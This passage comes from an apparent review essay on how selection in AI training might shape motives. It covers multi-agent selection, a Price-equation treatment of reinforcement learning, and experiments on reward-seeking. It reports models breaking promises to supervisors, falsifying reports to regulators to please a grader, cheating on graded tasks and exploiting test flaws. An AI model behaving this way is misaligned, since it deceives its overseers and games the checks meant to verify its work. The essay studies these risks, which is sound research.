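The first premise has the best support. Simulated footballers learned to pass although they were rewarded for goals and for moving the ball, and the simulated sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study learned to punish price cuts although they were rewarded for profit. But these are skills, and an agent can have a skill without wanting anything beyond the score it helps to raise.

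Interaction can also favour good traits. One reader of Ngo's second post pointed out that human honesty evolved among interacting people, just as deception did. Another replied that honesty spread because groups gained from it, and that AI agents dealing with humans would face no such group pressure. They disagree about the level of selection, which Ngo's first premise does not specify.

The second premise infers motives from behaviour, but selection acts only on behaviour. A policy that seeks apples and one that seeks red things do equally well where only apples are red. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, addresses this in its behavioural selection model. A "cognitive pattern", such as a goal or a habit, gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to keep it, but its final likelihood also depends on its initial likelihood. In one example, a coding agent's reward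 is the number of tests passed plus a score from another model. An agent that wants to write good code, one that wants tests to pass and one that wants reward may all write the same program. They are then equally successful, so their relative likelihood after training depends on how likely each was at the start.

In *The selfish machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object to Hendrycks's version. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent people direct it. Developers choose which AI systems to copy much as breeders choose animals, and they can select for docility and obedience even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agree, however, that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision could be very dangerous.

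The dispute continued in 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that "evolvable AI" is a threat. Boudry answered that AI is domesticated, not feral, and so not yet a Darwinian threat. The three replied that the danger is too grave to leave to intuition. Pilgrim and colleagues observe that arguments about this have mostly been abstract.

Domestication is a good objection to the claim that selection must produce selfish AI, but it is weaker evidence that selection is harmless, because breeders control only the traits they look at. Breeding from the best-laying hens, for example, spread aggression. Similarly, Pilgrim and colleagues' market charged agents for tokens and lost accuracy, which was correlated with token use. No agent in that market was pursuing its own interest, so selection can do harm without producing selfish motives.

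### What each level favours

If selection does shape motives, the level at which it acts should affect which motives develop. Copying unrelated agents based on their own scores would most likely produce competitive motives, while copying whole teams would most likely produce loyalty to partners, perhaps with hostility to rivals if few teams compete.

Neither motive extends to the people who run the training. They have no place in the population, so a benefit to them affects selection only if the scoring rule counts it. Suppose a behaviour costs an agent or team c points and gives people a benefit h, and the score adds λ points for each unit of that benefit. The behaviour spreads if

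λh > c.

With λ = 0, no benefit to people is large enough. Even with a higher λ, the score can count only benefits that an evaluator can detect, so an agent may gain as much by making its work look more useful as by making it more useful.

Loyalty to partners might extend to people if agents came to treat people as teammates. Selection among teams of AI agents does not test this, because when no people are present, an agent that helps everyone scores the same as one that helps only other AI agents. Hendrycks adds that kin and group selection could work against people, since AI agents may be more like each other than like humans.

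*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models selection by people on a "lineage", meaning all the copies of one agent, such as the deployed instances of a model. In each situation an instance takes either a task action or an alternative, and p is the probability that people reward the task action. All instances face the same outcome in a given generation, so a lineage whose instances all choose wrongly leaves no copies. In the simplest case, instances that choose correctly leave equal numbers of copies and the others leave none. If a share f of the instances takes the task action, long-run growth depends on

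p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

which is greatest when f = p. For example, if the alternative is to stop and ask for permission, and people reward this one time in five, selection favours stopping one time in five. If the scorer counts only finished tasks, p is 1 everywhere. Selection then favours finishing the task even where people would have wanted the agent to stop.

### Selection among behaviours inside one model

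Reinforcement learning can also spread a trait within a single model. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible answers as a population and derive the Price equation for it. Each pair of a prompt and an answer has a trait score, s, such as 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it does not. Let T be the average of s over everything the model might write, and ω the probability of an answer after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

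ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs).

In this equation ω takes the place of fitness, and its average is always 1. The transmission term is zero for any trait that can be measured from the text alone, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it. The term can be nonzero for traits measured inside the network, since training can change how the network represents a concept.

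Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions that come with a hint from the user. Half its answers follow the hint, which is right 75 per cent of the time, and half come from doing the sum, which the model gets right 50 per cent of the time. A correct answer earns one point whether or not it follows the hint, so the average reward is 0.625. If a training step multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by 1 + 0.4 × (its average reward − 0.625), the factor is 1.05 for following the hint and 0.95 for doing the sum. The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent. This increase of 0.025 equals the covariance between following the hint and the factor.

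Soubki and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model. They rewarded only correct answers and varied the share of training hints that were right from 10 to 90 per cent. They measured how much a wrong hint changed the model's answers to 512 other questions. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

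The measured changes closely matched the covariance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two are equal by definition for a fixed trait score, and the experiment mainly tests whether a modest sample can estimate them. ω includes every change in probability, even those due to chance, so a trait can count as a "hitchhiker" under the paper's definition without being correlated with reward.

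Selection among answers differs from selection among agents in several ways. Overwriting an agent in PBT erases everything that only that agent had learned, but a model can still give an answer that training has made less likely. Answers all come from the same weights and have no separate lines of descent, so reinforcing one changes the probability of others, including answers to prompts that never appeared in training. Altruism between answers also makes little sense, because an answer has no copies of its own to sacrifice for another answer.

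Both kinds of selection can occur in the same run. In a PBT population, learning is part of the transmission term in the equation for agents, and the equation for answers divides that learning into separate terms.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

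A simple calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose training lasts 200 rounds, and each round multiplies the odds of any behaviour that succeeds in it by 1.1. A habit that works in one environment gains only in the rounds spent there, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing it gains in every round. Suppose also that this strategy starts out a million times rarer than each habit.

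| Number of environments | Rounds in each | General strategy's odds at the end, relative to a habit's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 50 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 28 |

The total amount of training is the same in every row. The calculation assumes that the general strategy gets as much reward as the habits, and that practising it in one environment makes it more likely in the others. *Physics of RL* similarly concludes from its own toy model that enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate, even if it is very unlikely at the start.

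This is awkward for trainers, because varied training is also the standard remedy for narrow habits. It may also matter for populations of agents, since opponents that keep changing make training more varied.

### Measuring reward-seeking

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves identically to one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so a model that merely has habits that earn reward does not count.

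The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. For the other, the two preferences were swapped. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish a programming task only by breaking that promise.

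They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader wants completion | Promises broken if the grader wants honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader over the leadership in both cases. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader wanted honesty. The documents about a grader that wants completion did not make it less honest, since it had broken the promise about as often before reading them. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the two copies again differed little for the early version and a lot for the late one.

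Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over four stages of the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents. But the increase was clear in only some of the tests.

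Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Averaged over the grader's three rivals, gpt-oss-120b, an open model, shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by 33 percentage points, and a version trained to exploit flaws in its tests shifted by 86 points. Kimi K2.5 shifted by 2 points, and the version of it trained to exploit flaws shifted by 15.

Reinforcement learning does not seem to always produce reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 and Olmo runs differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show which feature of o3's training mattered.

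Neither case involved a population of agents, so these results bear on Ngo's second premise but not on his first. They suggest that training can produce a general tendency to pursue what goes along with success, which here was the grader's approval. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seekers as one kind of "fitness-seeker", a class of agents that pursue some version of being selected. In a population, different kinds of fitness-seeker could have different goals. The capture-the-flag agents, for example, learned from their own internal rewards, but the algorithm copied those that won. A reward-seeker there would care about events such as picking up a flag, while an agent that sought to be copied would care about winning.

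### Do motives carry over to new settings?

Experiments on the third premise have had mixed results. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving immoral answers on unrelated subjects. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. This model cheated on other graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view.

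Motives learned in training can therefore stay tied to the cues present there. But Qi and colleagues' model is a weak test of Ngo's premise, because Claude first learned from human writing, while Ngo had in mind agents that spent a long early training period competing with each other.

His own proposal is to reward obedience during that early training. People, or characters representing them, would give the agents instructions inside the simulated world, and the agents would receive large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that reward correlates with obedience and little else. Some instructions might even be ones that nobody would want carried out in the real world.

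One reader of the post objected that an agent might obey only because it has inferred that obedience protects itself and its resources, not because it wants to obey. Ngo replied that timing should help, since starting to train obedience 20 per cent of the way through training, say, is very different from starting 99 per cent of the way through. Another reader imagined an automatic judge that tells agents to jump and keeps those that stay off the ground longest, which would select agents that leap from cliffs.

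The same reader noticed a problem that arises only in groups. If agents obey a voice from the sky, one of them can benefit by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Selection would then favour agents that ignore any instruction not in the exact form they know from training. This is the falsebeard problem again, and it could lead agents to obey a particular format more than they obey people.

### When a group has a goal

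In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues list selection pressures and emergent agency as separate risk factors. They say that selection pressures, including competition, can favour harmful dispositions in AI agents. They use "emergent agency" to mean that a collection of agents can have capabilities or goals that its members lack. The two could be connected if selection acted on groups strongly enough to give them goals of their own.

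Selection can favor traits that belong to a group as a whole only if new groups resemble the groups they come from. Suppose a game for pairs requires one attacker and one defender, and half of a large population attacks while the other half defends. If partners meet at random, half the pairs have one of each. If a trainer copies those pairs whole, every pair in the next round will be well matched. If the trainer instead copies their members and mixes them, the population is still half attackers and half defenders, so only half the new pairs match. Selection has no effect in this second case because the useful trait is the pairing, which the trainer didn't copy. Selection for such traits requires MLS2, in which groups produce daughter groups.

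The group must also suppress conflict among its members, because selection within the group can otherwise undo what selection between groups builds. Gardner and Grafen speak of group adaptation only where the members are clones or there is no competition within the group.

Animals come close to this standard. The trillions of cells in a human body descend from one fertilised egg, so they start out almost identical. Most can leave no descendants outside the body, so they can spread their genes only by helping the egg and sperm cells. Cancer occurs when this control fails. A tumour's cells multiply at the body's expense, but with rare exceptions they die with it, so each new body starts again from a single cell. Biologists call the origin of such bodies a major transition in evolution, because cells that used to reproduce alone became parts of something larger. Müller and colleagues warn of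 a new transition of this kind, involving AI.

Few of the groups in AI training meet both conditions.

| Group | Do new groups resemble old ones? | Do members compete with each other for places? |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag pair | No, partners keep changing | Yes |
| Mixed robot team, copied by team score | Hardly, each new robot has different parents | No |
| Clonal robot team | Yes, through one shared genome | No |
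| AlphaStar's league | The league left no daughter leagues | No, each agent keeps its place |
| Copies of one language model | Yes, if the next version is trained from the same model | No, if the company keeps or replaces all copies together |

The last row is probably the closest match to an animal's body. The copies have the same weights, much as cells have the same genes, and they can take on different jobs. If customers choose between models from several companies, whole sets of copies succeed or fail together. But copies with different experiences can behave differently, so they can still come into conflict despite having identical weights. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread a little like a disease between copies of one model as they read each other's work.

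Selection can adapt a group that meets both conditions. To have a goal, the group should also find another way to reach its usual result when something blocks the first. One could test this by removing a member or blocking the usual route. If a clonal team carried on as before and failed, it would have adaptations but no goal.

Groups can also pass this kind of test without any history of group selection. In Calvano and colleagues' study, markets returned to high prices after a price cut as if high prices were their goal, even though no market had ever been copied to make new ones.
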